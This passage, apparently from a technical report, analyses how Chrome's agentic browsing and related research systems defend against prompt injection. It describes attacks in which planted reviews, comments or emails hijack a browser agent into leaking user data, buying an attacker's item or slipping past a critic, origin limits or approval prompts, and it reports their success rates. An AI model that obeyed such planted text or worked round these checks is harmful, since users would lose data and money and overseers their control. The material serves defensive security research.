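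Feedback makes a mistaken veto less harmful, because the planner can look for another way to finish the task. But it also gives a hijacked planner another chance to get a harmful action approved. Suppose the critic wrongly approves 10% of harmful proposals (an illustrative figure), and the planner tries a new version after each veto. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three and 41% after five. The risk therefore depends on how many failures Chrome allows before it involves the user, and Parker does not give that number.

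### What Google has and has not published

Google has not published the exact metadata, how often the critic vetoes an action, or how many of its vetoes are mistaken. Some clues come from Chromium, the open-source project that Google builds Chrome on.

Chromium's *actions data.proto* (2025) defines the format in which Chrome receives the agent's actions. A click has a target, a mouse button, a choice of single or double click, and a tab number. The target is an item number or a pair of coordinates, plus an identifier for the document. A typing action also contains the text to type, and a navigation contains the address to open. The format has no field for a button's label or for the planner's reason for clicking it.

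Nothing in that file links these fields to the critic, which may well receive more information. It probably has to, because these fields alone wouldn't show whether a click on item 412 in tab 3 adds a shirt to the basket or publishes a review.

The critic doesn't appear to be in the public code. The safety checks in Chromium's *execution engine* (2025), the part that carries out actions, cover addresses, origins and tabs. Chromium's *actor features* (2025), a list of switches for the agent's functions, has no switch for a critic, and no file in the main folder of Chromium's agent code is named for one. Names and comments in the execution engine refer to approvals and instructions from a "server", so the critic may run on Google's servers and check an action before it reaches the browser, though Parker does not say where it runs.

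Outside researchers may be unable to read the critic's instructions or count its vetoes. In that case, they can only set up test pages and observe what Chrome's agent does, without always knowing which safeguard stopped it.

### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Parker names two partial inspirations for the critic. One is the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (2023). Willison divides the work between two language models:

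- **The privileged model** receives the user's request and can use tools, such as sending an email, but never reads untrusted content.
- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted content but cannot use any tools.

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes results between the privileged and quarantined models. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a label and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model can then have the controller show the user the summary without seeing the text itself. Willison conceded that the pattern makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

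*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a gap in the pattern. Planted text cannot change the steps that the privileged model orders, but it can change the data those steps use. If the user asks an assistant to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute their own address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

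CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where data came from. For the shopping task, the privileged model would see only the user's request and write a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might look up blue shirts, extract each price, pick the cheapest shirt under $20, and order it to the saved address. The quarantined model would read the product pages and return only the values the program needs, such as a price.

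A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies written as ordinary code. For example, a policy could allow a delivery address that came from the user or their account but block one that came from a review. The check is deterministic, so no wording in a review can make the interpreter skip it.

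On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee follows from how the interpreter works and does not depend on a model resisting the attacks. However, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system, and someone has to write and maintain the policies. It also cannot guarantee that the quarantined model extracts the correct price.

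The design of Chrome's critic draws on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, which keep one model away from untrusted content. In those designs the protected model decides what to do, whereas in Chrome a planner that reads untrusted content decides and the protected model can only reject its actions. Planted text can therefore still change the agent's plan, and the critic has to detect the change.

The critic doesn't replace CaMeL's tracking of data either. If the planner proposes typing an address at the checkout, CaMeL's interpreter has a record of where the address came from. The critic judges whether entering the address fits the purchase, and an address supplied by an attacker may well pass that check. Chrome's origin limits control some data flows between sites, but not the flow from a review to a form on the same shop's site.

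A planner that reads the page is still much easier to use on the web, where an agent often doesn't know what the next page looks like before opening it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a stricter design, INTACT, which shows the deciding model one page element at a time without the text of any other. This model cannot compare values across elements, so it could not pick the cheapest shirt from prices in separate parts of a page. INTACT also needed 55 model calls and 83 seconds to plan an average task, compared with one call and 2.5 seconds for a planner that read the whole page. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would remove much of the delay.

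### What other checkers read

Google's cloud agent has a different check, the Action Safety Agent, which sits between its planner and outside websites and apps. Google writes that this check first blocks abusive automation, such as spam and bulk purchasing. Then, just before an action that would change something on a website or in a connected app, it compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. If the action has real-world impact, it pauses and asks the user to confirm, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site or tool.

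The record of earlier steps could help with judging actions that depend on context. Typing an address is normal after opening the checkout but suspicious after opening a review form. Parker does not mention any such record for Chrome's critic. However, Chrome's critic checks each proposed action, while the final comparison in the cloud agent covers only actions that change something. That comparison might not cover opening the user's inbox and reading a message, but it would cover sending the message to someone else.

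Google does not say whether the Action Safety Agent sees page content. The record of steps could include some of it indirectly, for instance in search terms or text the agent has typed.

Brave, a competing browser maker, announced a similar checker in December 2025 for its experimental AI browsing mode, as Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported. According to Brave, its "alignment checker" reads the instructions given to the agent, the user's request and the agent model's response, but doesn't receive raw website content directly. Brave claims only that this reduces the risk of subversion.

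Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the operations the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the results of those calls from the checker's input because they may contain untrusted text, and a separate detector scans them for injections. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, so a hijacked agent cannot use them to persuade the checker. To save time, a fast filter examines each operation first, and the checker reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

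| Checker | What it reads | What it does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered untrusted web content |
| Google's Action Safety Agent | The original request, the steps so far and the exact action | Google does not specify |
| Brave's alignment checker | The agent's instructions, the user's request and the agent model's response | Raw website content |
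| Claude Code's checker | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Tool results and the agent's own messages |

### Whether isolation protects the critic

Parker's claim that web content cannot poison the critic directly is plausible, and this protection is useful. Unlike the planner, the critic does not read the whole page, so an attacker cannot expect it to see instructions planted in a review.

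The proposal is the weak point because the planner that writes it has read the review. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* warned that once a model has received untrusted page content, developers must treat its output as potentially unsafe. An attacker who controls the planner may therefore be able to send the critic a message through the proposal.

How much an attacker can send to the critic depends on the action. In Chromium's format, a click consists of numbers and fixed options, which leave almost no room for a message. Typing and navigation contain free text, which a hijacked planner could fill with arguments aimed at the critic. Google could filter this text or replace it with a short description, such as "enters a postal address", which would be consistent with Parker's word "unfiltered". But if the critic sees only the description, it cannot tell whose address the planner entered.

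Button labels raise a similar difficulty. The critic needs to know what a button does, but the label comes from the page, and attackers choose the labels on their own buttons. Iqbal illustrated the danger by inserting one attack into each of 1,091 real web pages and instructing the deciding model to follow planted instructions, to simulate a compromised agent. The planner that read whole pages followed the attack on 73.1% of them. INTACT's planner followed it on 12.8%, and INTACT would have asked for the user's consent before acting in each of those cases.

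Of INTACT's 140 failures, 132 came from attacks that told the agent to use form elements the attacker had added. In 101 of them, the model chose to click the attacker's "Continue" button, which looks like a normal next step to a model that cannot see the rest of the page. INTACT isolates the planner, so these rates don't predict how often Chrome's critic would fail. But a critic that receives only the proposed click on "Continue" has little basis for rejecting it.

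Limited context can also lead to mistaken vetoes. To reach the checkout, an agent may have to dismiss a cookie notice, enter a postcode or create an account, none of which the user mentioned. When Iqbal compared plans for the same tasks without attacks, an AI judge rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans as inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the whole-page planner's. Isolation explains only part of this gap. About a fifth of the steps missing from INTACT's plans involved elements that the model had examined but made a different decision about. Many of the other missing steps involved elements that INTACT had not examined because it looked at only part of each page.

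Anthropic writes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its checker may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the checker doesn't know enough about the user's systems, and that it may occasionally block a harmless action.

The critic and the planner may also share weaknesses, because Google built both with Gemini. An attack succeeds only if the planner follows it and the critic then approves the resulting action. Suppose the planner follows 8.5% of attacks, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 competition. If the critic approves 10% of the resulting actions, 0.85% of attacks succeed. If shared weaknesses lead the critic to approve half of those actions, 4.25% succeed. An attacker who can test many texts will look for ones that work on both models.

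The planner and critic receive different information, which should make their errors less alike. This protection would weaken if the planner sent the critic its explanation of each action, because a planner that treated a malicious step as necessary for the task would pass on that reasoning. Anthropic prevents this by removing the agent's messages, but Parker doesn't specify whether Chrome's metadata includes the planner's reasons.

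### Results from comparable checkers

Google has not published results for the critic, so the closest evidence comes from other systems that compare an agent's behaviour with the user's request.

In *The Task Shield* (2024), Jia, Wu and colleagues tested a checker that extracts the instructions from each message, including tool results, and assesses whether they contribute to the user's goals. If an instruction or tool call doesn't, the checker gives the agent feedback, much as Chrome's critic does. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 2.07% of the time, compared with about 48% without a defence. The agent still completed 69.79% of its tasks under attack. Unlike Chrome's critic, Task Shield reads untrusted text, so an attacker can write text aimed at it.

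Meta's AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo for *LlamaFirewall*, a set of open-source safeguards for agents. It lowered the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding a classifier that scans text for injections lowered the attack success rate further, to 1.75%.

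These results suggest that a second model can catch many actions that don't fit the request. However, a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the measured rates, because both teams used attacks prepared in advance. Spotlighting also did well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but not against adaptive ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that Claude Code's checker matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Manual review is a weak standard, since users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that approval can become a habit.

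Outside testing gives a better idea of how the checker handles attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses they found, the checker missed 7% of attacks on a separate test set, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs, another evaluator, made 720 attempts across 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Code with the checker switched on. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a comparable automatic reviewer.

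If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. They probably weren't, because there were only 72 scenarios. The result also reflects the whole system, including the agent model's own resistance to attacks, so it doesn't show how many attacks the checker stopped.

A coding agent is also easier to check than a browser agent in one respect. A command to delete a folder includes the folder's name, so a checker can often judge the command without reading anything else. A click contains only a position or an item number, so the checker needs information from the page to know what the click will do.

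### Checking the three example attacks

The critic is well suited to stopping the off-task attack, because opening the user's webmail doesn't fit the request. A variant of the critic also checks navigation to new origins. If the agent still reaches the inbox, it has to open the third site and enter the private data there, which gives the critic more chances to reject an action. The attack is most likely to succeed with an excuse that makes the webmail seem relevant, such as a discount code that the shop has supposedly emailed. It would also be harder to stop if the user had asked the agent to use their email for the task, because opening the inbox would then be a legitimate step.

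A rule based on origins cannot help with the same-site leak, but the critic can, because posting a review is not part of buying a shirt. However, the planner may also have to type the user's address during a legitimate purchase. The critic can distinguish the two actions only if the metadata identifies the form, or at least makes clear that the final click will publish a review. The Action Safety Agent should be able to distinguish them more easily, because it sees the earlier steps and the exact action. If it treats a public post as having real-world impact, it will also ask the user before the agent publishes the address.

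The in-task attack is the hardest for the critic to catch. Putting the attacker's shirt in the basket is the kind of action the user asked for, and the critic cannot tell whether another shirt is cheaper without seeing the other prices. It could reject a red shirt or one that costs $35 if the metadata includes the colour and price. It could check more if the user's request were more detailed.

The critic may also miss a changed delivery address. If the user didn't mention an address, the critic has nothing to compare the new one with unless Chrome gives it the address saved in the user's account. CaMeL could block an address taken from a review because it records where the address came from. It would do less against a false price, since a review on the product page could mislead the quarantined model into extracting the wrong number, and the program would then choose the attacker's shirt.

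## Limiting which websites the agent can read and act on

The critic can approve a harmful action by mistake, so Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. A shopping agent that cannot open the user's webmail cannot copy messages from it, even if instructions planted in a review have taken over the planner and the critic has not detected it.

### Two lists of origins

Parker calls these limits Agent Origin Sets. In the full design, Chrome keeps two lists for each session:

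- **Read-only origins:** the model may receive content from these origins, but the agent cannot click or type on them.
- **Read-writable origins:** the agent may read these origins and also click and type on them.

Chrome does not send the model content from any other origin. Text planted on an unlisted site never reaches the planner, so the planner doesn't have to resist it.

The lists also limit where information can go, because the agent can collect information from any listed origin but can enter it only on a read-writable one. Each read-writable origin can receive information from every other listed origin, so with r read-only origins and w read-writable ones, information can move from one origin to another in w × (r + w − 1) ways.

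Suppose a user asks the agent to compare laptops at ten shops and write the results in an online notebook. If the shops are read-only and the notebook is read-writable, data can move along ten routes, one from each shop to the notebook. If all eleven origins are read-writable, there are 110 routes, and instructions planted in a review at one shop could make the agent type the user's private notes into a form at another.

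The limits also apply within a page, so the model does not receive the content of an embedded frame whose origin is not on the lists. Parker's illustration shows a web page with banner adverts as a person sees it, beside the agent's view without the adverts. Hiding frames blocks instructions planted in these adverts, but not those planted in a shop's reviews, which share its origin.

The planner can also use pages the user has explicitly shared during the session and results from tools that don't involve a web page, even though these don't come from listed origins. Chrome divides tool calls into reads and writes and checks that each call is appropriate for the task. Looking up a calendar entry would be a read, for example, and sending an invitation would be a write.

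### How an origin gets onto a list

The planner proposes an origin, and a trusted component called the gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. Like the critic, the gating function does not receive untrusted web content. When the planner tries to open a page on a new origin, a variant of the critic makes this decision before Chrome adds the origin and loads the page.

Chrome can enforce the lists deterministically, by comparing a page's origin with the entries, but a model still has to decide which origins go on them. If the gating function wrongly adds the user's webmail to a list, Chrome will give the agent the access that list allows.

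Attackers can also have some influence on the gating function's decisions. A planner that has read a planted review may propose origins named in the review, and an attacker can register a host name that sounds relevant to T-shirts or discounts. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) wrote that it was unclear how Google determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. Parker gives no error rates for the judgement.

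A page can also send the browser to another origin without a navigation command from the planner, and Chrome has the same critic check these moves. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in *CELLMATE* why checking only the planner's commands would not be enough. In their early experiments, an agent blocked from opening a site directly could still reach it by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

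Another check deals with leaks through web addresses. When a browser opens an address, it sends the server that address, including any data added to it. A hijacked planner could therefore leak a user's postcode by opening an address that contains it, without typing anything into a form. This would work even on a read-only origin, because the browser has to request a page to read it.

Chrome prevents this with a deterministic rule that limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones. A new address containing someone's private data would not qualify. The choice between known addresses can still reveal very little information. Picking one page out of 1,000 conveys at most about ten bits, or little more than one character of text.

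Parker does not explain how Chrome knows that an address is public. The rule could also interfere with legitimate tasks, since the address of an order confirmation or a privately shared document is not public. The agent would presumably have to reach such pages by clicking links.

### A recipe and a grocery basket

Suppose the user asks the agent to find a lasagne recipe at `recipes.example` and put the ingredients in a basket at `grocer.example`. The table lists the sets at each step. Its last column shows a simpler version with only a read-writable list, assuming every site the agent visits must be added to it.

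| Step | Read-only | Read-writable | With a read-writable list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the task | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| The gating function admits the recipe site | `recipes.example` | Empty | `recipes.example` |
| The agent reads the recipe, next to an advert from `ads.example` | `recipes.example` (Chrome hides the advert) | Empty | `recipes.example` (the agent may see the advert) |
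| The gating function admits the grocer | `recipes.example` | `grocer.example` | `recipes.example`, `grocer.example` |
| The agent searches for pasta and fills the basket | No change | No change | No change |
| A planted comment sends the agent to the user's webmail, and the gating function refuses | No change | No change | No change |
| A planted comment tells the agent to post the user's grocery order under the recipe | No change (Chrome blocks the typing) | No change | No change (the lists allow the typing) |

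The agent only needs to move information from the recipe to the grocer, and the full design allows only that. The simpler version also lets the agent copy the user's order, or the delivery address on the grocer's account page, into a public comment under the recipe.

Real websites make the read-only list harder to use. The recipe site may show a cookie notice that the agent can't dismiss, because Chrome does not allow clicks on a read-only origin. A shop may place its card form in a frame from a payment company, so the gating function would have to admit that company before the agent could fill in the form. Parker does not say whether an origin can move from one list to the other during a task.

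### What Chrome runs now

Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome's first version "just tracks the read-writeable set", because Google could not find the right balance without seeing how users' tasks interact with the limits. He said Google would tune the system but gave no date for the read-only list.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers, including Gemini in Chrome. When they asked Gemini about a page, it could report the contents of embedded frames from other origins, including parts that were scrolled out of view. It also read text that the user had typed into the page, except in password fields. The limits on frames might work differently when the agent carries out a longer task than when it answers questions about a page. However, the researchers concluded that auto browse also met the preconditions for stealing data across origins if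 an injection succeeded.

They did not find an injection that worked on Chrome. In their simple test, auto browse refused to follow instructions on a page, but they were not trying to build sophisticated attacks. On ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, they completed the theft both from a frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame.

Gemini in Chrome also carried its conversation from one tab to another and drew on earlier chats, so information from one site could reach a task on another without the agent returning to the first. A false claim on a malicious page could spread the same way, even if the page contained no instructions for the agent. Parker does not say whether the origin lists cover information from earlier chats.

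Chromium's list of switches gives a mixed picture of the code:

- **Navigation checks are on.** Chromium applies its checks on navigation between origins by default. Another file in the same code, from Chromium (2025), applies them unless someone turns off that feature or starts the browser with the agent's safety checks disabled.
- **The checks use origins, not sites.** By default, `help.shop.example` therefore counts as separate from `shop.example`.
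- **Confirmation of new origins is off.** The options for confirming navigation to new origins, and for asking the user about them, are both off by default.
- **Hiding frames in screenshots is not active by default.** An option for this exists, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is itself off.

These are only default values, which Google can change for Chrome users without altering the code. The gating function may also run on Google's servers, so the switches are not proof that Chrome admits new origins without checking them.

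In the most recent official description, *Future Mode Part 2*, published in August 2026, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome limits the agent to "origins strictly relevant to the immediate task". He mentions neither a read-only list nor hidden frames. Google has therefore said publicly that Chrome restricts where the agent can act, but it has published nothing confirming that the rest of the design is in use.

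Companies can add their own limits. Berschadski writes that Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid version for organisations, applies an employer's data-protection rules to both employees and the agent. The agent also cannot open or export data that the employee has no permission to use.

### Outbound link rules for the cloud agent

Gemini's cloud agent has a similar protection against leaks through web addresses. Google describes deterministic rules outside the model that restrict which addresses and outside services the agent can open or send information to. These rules work alongside Safe Browsing.

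In Google's example, the agent is investigating a high electricity bill and reads a fake promotional email in the user's inbox. The email contains hidden instructions to collect details from other messages and send them to an outside link. A rule on where the agent may send data can still stop the leak, even if every classifier has missed the hidden text. A rule against opening webmail would not help, because the agent has a legitimate reason to be in the inbox.

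The cloud agent can also run code, which could send data out without using the browser. A separate component, Policy Guardian, therefore checks outbound requests, commands, scripts and file changes. It applies fixed rules to routine operations and passes doubtful ones to a model, which compares them with the user's request and the session so far.

Google has not published the outbound rules. It does not say whether they resemble Chrome's limit to known public addresses, or whether the cloud agent keeps a list of origins for each task. The rules appear to concern where information goes, so they may not prevent a harmful action on a site the agent is allowed to use.

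### Asking the user about each transfer

The same-origin policy controls scripts and does not keep a list of sites for each task. Agent Origin Sets apply a similar boundary to the agent, but let information move between sites that the gating function has admitted. Another approach is to stop and ask the user each time the agent is about to carry information from one origin to another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, first measured how often agents move data across origins when they shouldn't. In their benchmark, SOPBench, the agent completes an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as an email or a bank account. It then visits a page on another origin, such as a Reddit thread or an online form, where an attacker has planted instructions to reveal that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly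 the data the attacker wanted.

The five browsers were VisualWebArena, SeeAct, BrowserOS, Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome was not among them. The six models were GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google.

When BrowserOS ran GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks leaked data into Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on where the private data came from. Attacks that software had improved through repeated attempts did so in 31% to 73% of runs. With either method, nearly every run leaked data into online forms, which the attacker controls completely. Comet running Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the data in 100 of 150 runs. This shows that the attacks can work on a Gemini model in another company's browser, but not how well Chrome would resist them.

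Agents also moved data across origins without an attack. When the researchers embedded a private page in another page and asked BrowserOS to summarise everything into a text box, it copied private data into the outer page every time. They saw no violations when the agent visited clean pages one after the other. Chrome's plan to hide unrelated frames would address the embedded-frame case.

To prevent violations, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS. It labels each item the agent reads with its origin. When the agent summarises or combines information, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier items it used and gives the result their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and asks the user to approve any mismatch.

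SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00 on the benchmark. It made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent's scores on four sets of ordinary tasks did not change significantly. However, Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer that the user has approved as a violation, so the violation rate does not measure how often real users would approve a malicious one.

The labels are another weak point, because a model has to infer which information went into each new piece of text. Labels inferred by GPT-5.4 and o3 closely matched human labels, but GPT-5.4 mini did less well. Handwritten attacks that planted text to mislead the labelling barely raised the violation rate. Optimised attacks raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. SOPGuard compares origins using a fixed rule, but the result can be wrong if the model has labelled the text incorrectly.

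### Tracking information instead of websites

Origin-based rules treat everything on a site alike, even though a shop's price list is reliable, its reviews are untrusted and the user's saved address is private. Information-flow control instead labels each item by whether its source can be trusted and who may read it, and the labels stay with the information as the agent uses it. CaMeL does this for agents with clearly defined tools.

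*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents. A website's operator labels the elements of each page, for example marking reviews as untrusted and the saved address as readable only by the user and the shop. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

SPIDES replaces untrusted or private content with placeholders, so the main model can tell that a review exists but cannot read it. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the main model can send the hidden text to a quarantined model for processing, and the answer also stays hidden. The main model can also reveal the text to itself, but SPIDES then treats all of its later decisions as possibly influenced by an attacker.

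Fixed rules then decide which actions can go ahead:

- **Actions that might use the user's account,** such as clicking a button on a trusted site, require that no untrusted content has influenced the agent or the action.
- **Actions that only send information,** such as filling in a form without submitting it, are less restricted. They can go ahead if there is no untrusted influence, or if the receiving site is allowed to read the information.

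If an action fails these tests, SPIDES asks the user.

The researchers tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed collection of 28 websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving information between origins. They also wrote 56 attacks. To simulate a worst-case adversary, the test software replaced the model's output with the attacker's chosen actions once planted instructions reached the model, so the model's own resistance to the attack could not make up for a weak defence. For the six attacks that used false information instead of instructions, the models produced their own responses.

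In tests with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. UCM, an earlier defence that hides content written by other users but lets the agent receive limited answers about it, allowed 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks to succeed. It stopped every attack that used planted instructions, but 43% to 63% of the false-information attacks succeeded. That range is rough because there were only six such attacks.

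SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 86%, compared with about 91% for an undefended agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES did better than the undefended agent, partly because hiding passwords and other private documents avoided some refusals by the model's own safety filter. It also cost about twice as much to run, at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task. These results assume an ideal user who approves safe requests and rejects attacks.

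Zverev and colleagues give two counterexamples to using origins as the main security boundary. In the first, a user asks the agent to check whether a speaker on a deals website is cheaper than its usual price on a shopping search engine. The agent has to copy the product name from one site to the other, which is harmless. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of them.

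The second counterexample is a harmful leak within one origin. A private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The address never leaves the site, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES lets the agent type the address into the profile form, because both belong to the same site, but blocks the click that would publish it. Hiding the message and blocking the click together stopped the leak every time.

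### What carries over to Chrome

Chrome's design should interrupt the user less than SOPGuard in the speaker task, because the agent can copy the product name without asking if the gating function admits both sites. The leak into the public profile is a problem for both designs, because the agent may need to read and write on the social network to do what the user asked.

Of the 56 attacks in MicroNet, 17 send private information to a different site from the one with the planted text, which is the kind of transfer SOPGuard checks. Another 13 make the agent take a harmful action on a different site. Chrome's origin lists could stop both kinds of attack if the task does not require the other site, because they limit where the agent can act and send information.

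The remaining 26 attacks take place on the site that contains the planted text. A list of origins can stop these only if it makes the site read-only, and Google has not confirmed that Chrome uses that list. If the user has asked the agent to buy something or edit a profile there, the site has to be read-writable.

The success rates against SOPGuard do not predict how often attacks on Chrome would succeed. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard without a classifier, a critic or confirmation of purchases, which Chrome also has. They named Chrome's auto browse as an example of a browser agent but did not test it. It is still fair to test origin limits by assuming that the attacker controls the model, because these limits are supposed to work after the planner has been hijacked.

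Chrome could not adopt SPIDES yet, because websites do not provide the labels it relies on. By default, SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so a shop that forgot to label its reviews would leave its customers exposed to prompt injection. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to providing accessibility information, which many sites already do, but acknowledge that labels on changing pages would take work to maintain. SPIDES also reads a text outline of each page, while Google's Computer Use model works from screenshots, where hiding a review would mean covering part of the image.

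### Limiting what the agent can do within a site

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, controls the requests that the browser sends to a website. Unlike a click, a request to place an order has a definite meaning. In ceLLMate's design, the website publishes a list that matches its requests to actions, such as viewing the basket or placing an order, along with rules that can limit those actions. One rule might allow an order only if the total is below a given amount.

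At the start of a task, a model selects the necessary rules from the user's request alone, and the user confirms them. The rules stay fixed until the user changes them, whatever the agent reads. By contrast, Chrome's gating function considers new origins as the planner proposes them, which gives the agent more freedom but also gives an attacker more chances to influence a decision.

The best models selected the right rules more than 94% of the time. ceLLMate blocked the attacks in WASP, a set of tests for web agents, and increased the time taken by 7.25% to 15%. It does not track where information came from, so an attacker can still influence any action the rules allow. It also depends on work by website operators. The researchers listed 51 actions by hand for the software-development site GitLab, and ceLLMate adds no protection for actions missing from such a list.

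### The origin limits and the three example attacks

The table compares how the four approaches handle the recipe task and the three attacks on the T-shirt purchase. It assumes that websites provide whatever labels or rules each approach needs, and that the user trusts the recipe site and the shops.

| Approach | Copying the recipe to the grocer | Off-task attack | In-task attack | Same-site leak |
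|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Goes ahead | Blocked unless the gating function admits the sites | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| SOPGuard | Asks the user | Asks the user | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| SPIDES | Goes ahead | Asks the user if the agent has read the review | Asks the user if the agent has read the review | Asks the user if the agent has read the review |
| ceLLMate | Goes ahead | Blocked | Stopped only if it breaks a rule | Blocked if the rules exclude posting reviews |

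Origin limits work best against the off-task attack, because the gating function should refuse to admit the webmail. If it admits the webmail by mistake, the attacker still needs it to admit the site that would receive the private data, and the rule on known addresses makes it harder to hide the data in a link.

The attack is more dangerous if the user has asked the agent to find a discount code in their email, because the webmail site then belongs on the lists. In the full design, the site could be read-only, so the agent could find the code but not send messages. With only a read-writable list, the agent could email the data to the attacker from the user's own account, without needing a third site. Chrome would then depend on the critic and on asking the user before the agent sends a message.

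The origin lists allow the in-task attack, because the agent needs both read and write access to the shop to buy anything. ceLLMate could limit the agent to one order of up to $20, but the attacker's shirt might cost less than that. A rule against changing the address would help more. SPIDES protects best, because the agent can compare the shop's own prices without reading the reviews. If the agent reads a review, SPIDES asks the user before the agent can place the order.

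The same-site leak also passes Chrome's origin checks, but ceLLMate could block the request to post a review. Chrome relies on the classifier, the critic and the request for the user's approval to stop the leak.

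## Per-step safety checks in the Computer Use API

In Chrome, Google controls both the model that proposes an action and the browser that carries it out, so the critic can block an action. With the Computer Use API, the developer's own program carries out the proposed actions, so Google's safety check can classify a click as dangerous but cannot stop the program from making it.

Google DeepMind's per-step safety service runs outside the model and assesses every proposed action before the developer's program carries it out. Google doesn't describe any equivalent in the API to Chrome's critic or origin lists, so developers who want those protections have to build them.

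### One request, from screenshot to acknowledgement

Suppose a developer has built the shopping agent, and it has reached the checkout with a blue shirt in the basket. Google describes the exchange that follows:

1. The developer's program sends Gemini the user's request, a screenshot of the checkout page and its settings for the tool.
2. Gemini replies with a proposed click. The reply may include a safety decision, which classifies the action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked, with a short explanation.
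3. If the action is allowed, the program clicks. If it needs confirmation, the program shows the user the explanation and waits for an answer. If it is blocked, the program should stop or find another way to handle the interruption.
4. After the click, the program sends Gemini a new screenshot and the page's address. If the user had to confirm the action, the program also marks the safety decision as acknowledged.

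If the user refuses, the program can report the refusal to the model or end the task. According to Google, a reply without a safety decision also counts as permission. The program therefore cannot distinguish an action the service approved from one it failed to check.

Gemini can also propose several actions in one reply. The sample program in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* works through them in order and stops at the first one the user refuses, after carrying out the earlier ones.

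### Why the developer's code has to enforce the decision

The API detects when a program ignores a request for confirmation. A developer with the username anant-acog reported an error from the API after confirming a safety prompt in Google's own agent toolkit. The toolkit had apparently left out the acknowledgement, so the API rejected the next request.

This check has two weaknesses. The acknowledgement arrives with the screenshot taken after the action, so the API can reject the request only after the click has happened, which is too late if the click placed an order. The API also cannot verify that a person gave the acknowledgement, since a program can send the same value whether or not anyone saw the question.

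A developer who copied the sample code in Google's main guide unchanged would approve every action automatically. Its function for asking the user prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is clearly a placeholder, with a comment that mentions the alternative of terminating. Google Cloud's version of the sample code waits for the user to type yes or no.

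The same sample checks whether a safety decision is present but not which decision it is. If a blocked action arrives in the same form as one that needs confirmation, the code will treat the block as a confirmation request, which the user can approve.

The explanation shown to the user may also be less independent than the decision. In Google Cloud's example, the agent meets a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. The explanation is in the first person, as if by the agent, and arrives among the details of the proposed click. This suggests that the planner may write the explanation, although Google places the service outside the model. If so, a planner hijacked by a review could influence what the user reads before approving the action. A developer can reduce this risk by also showing the user the current screenshot.

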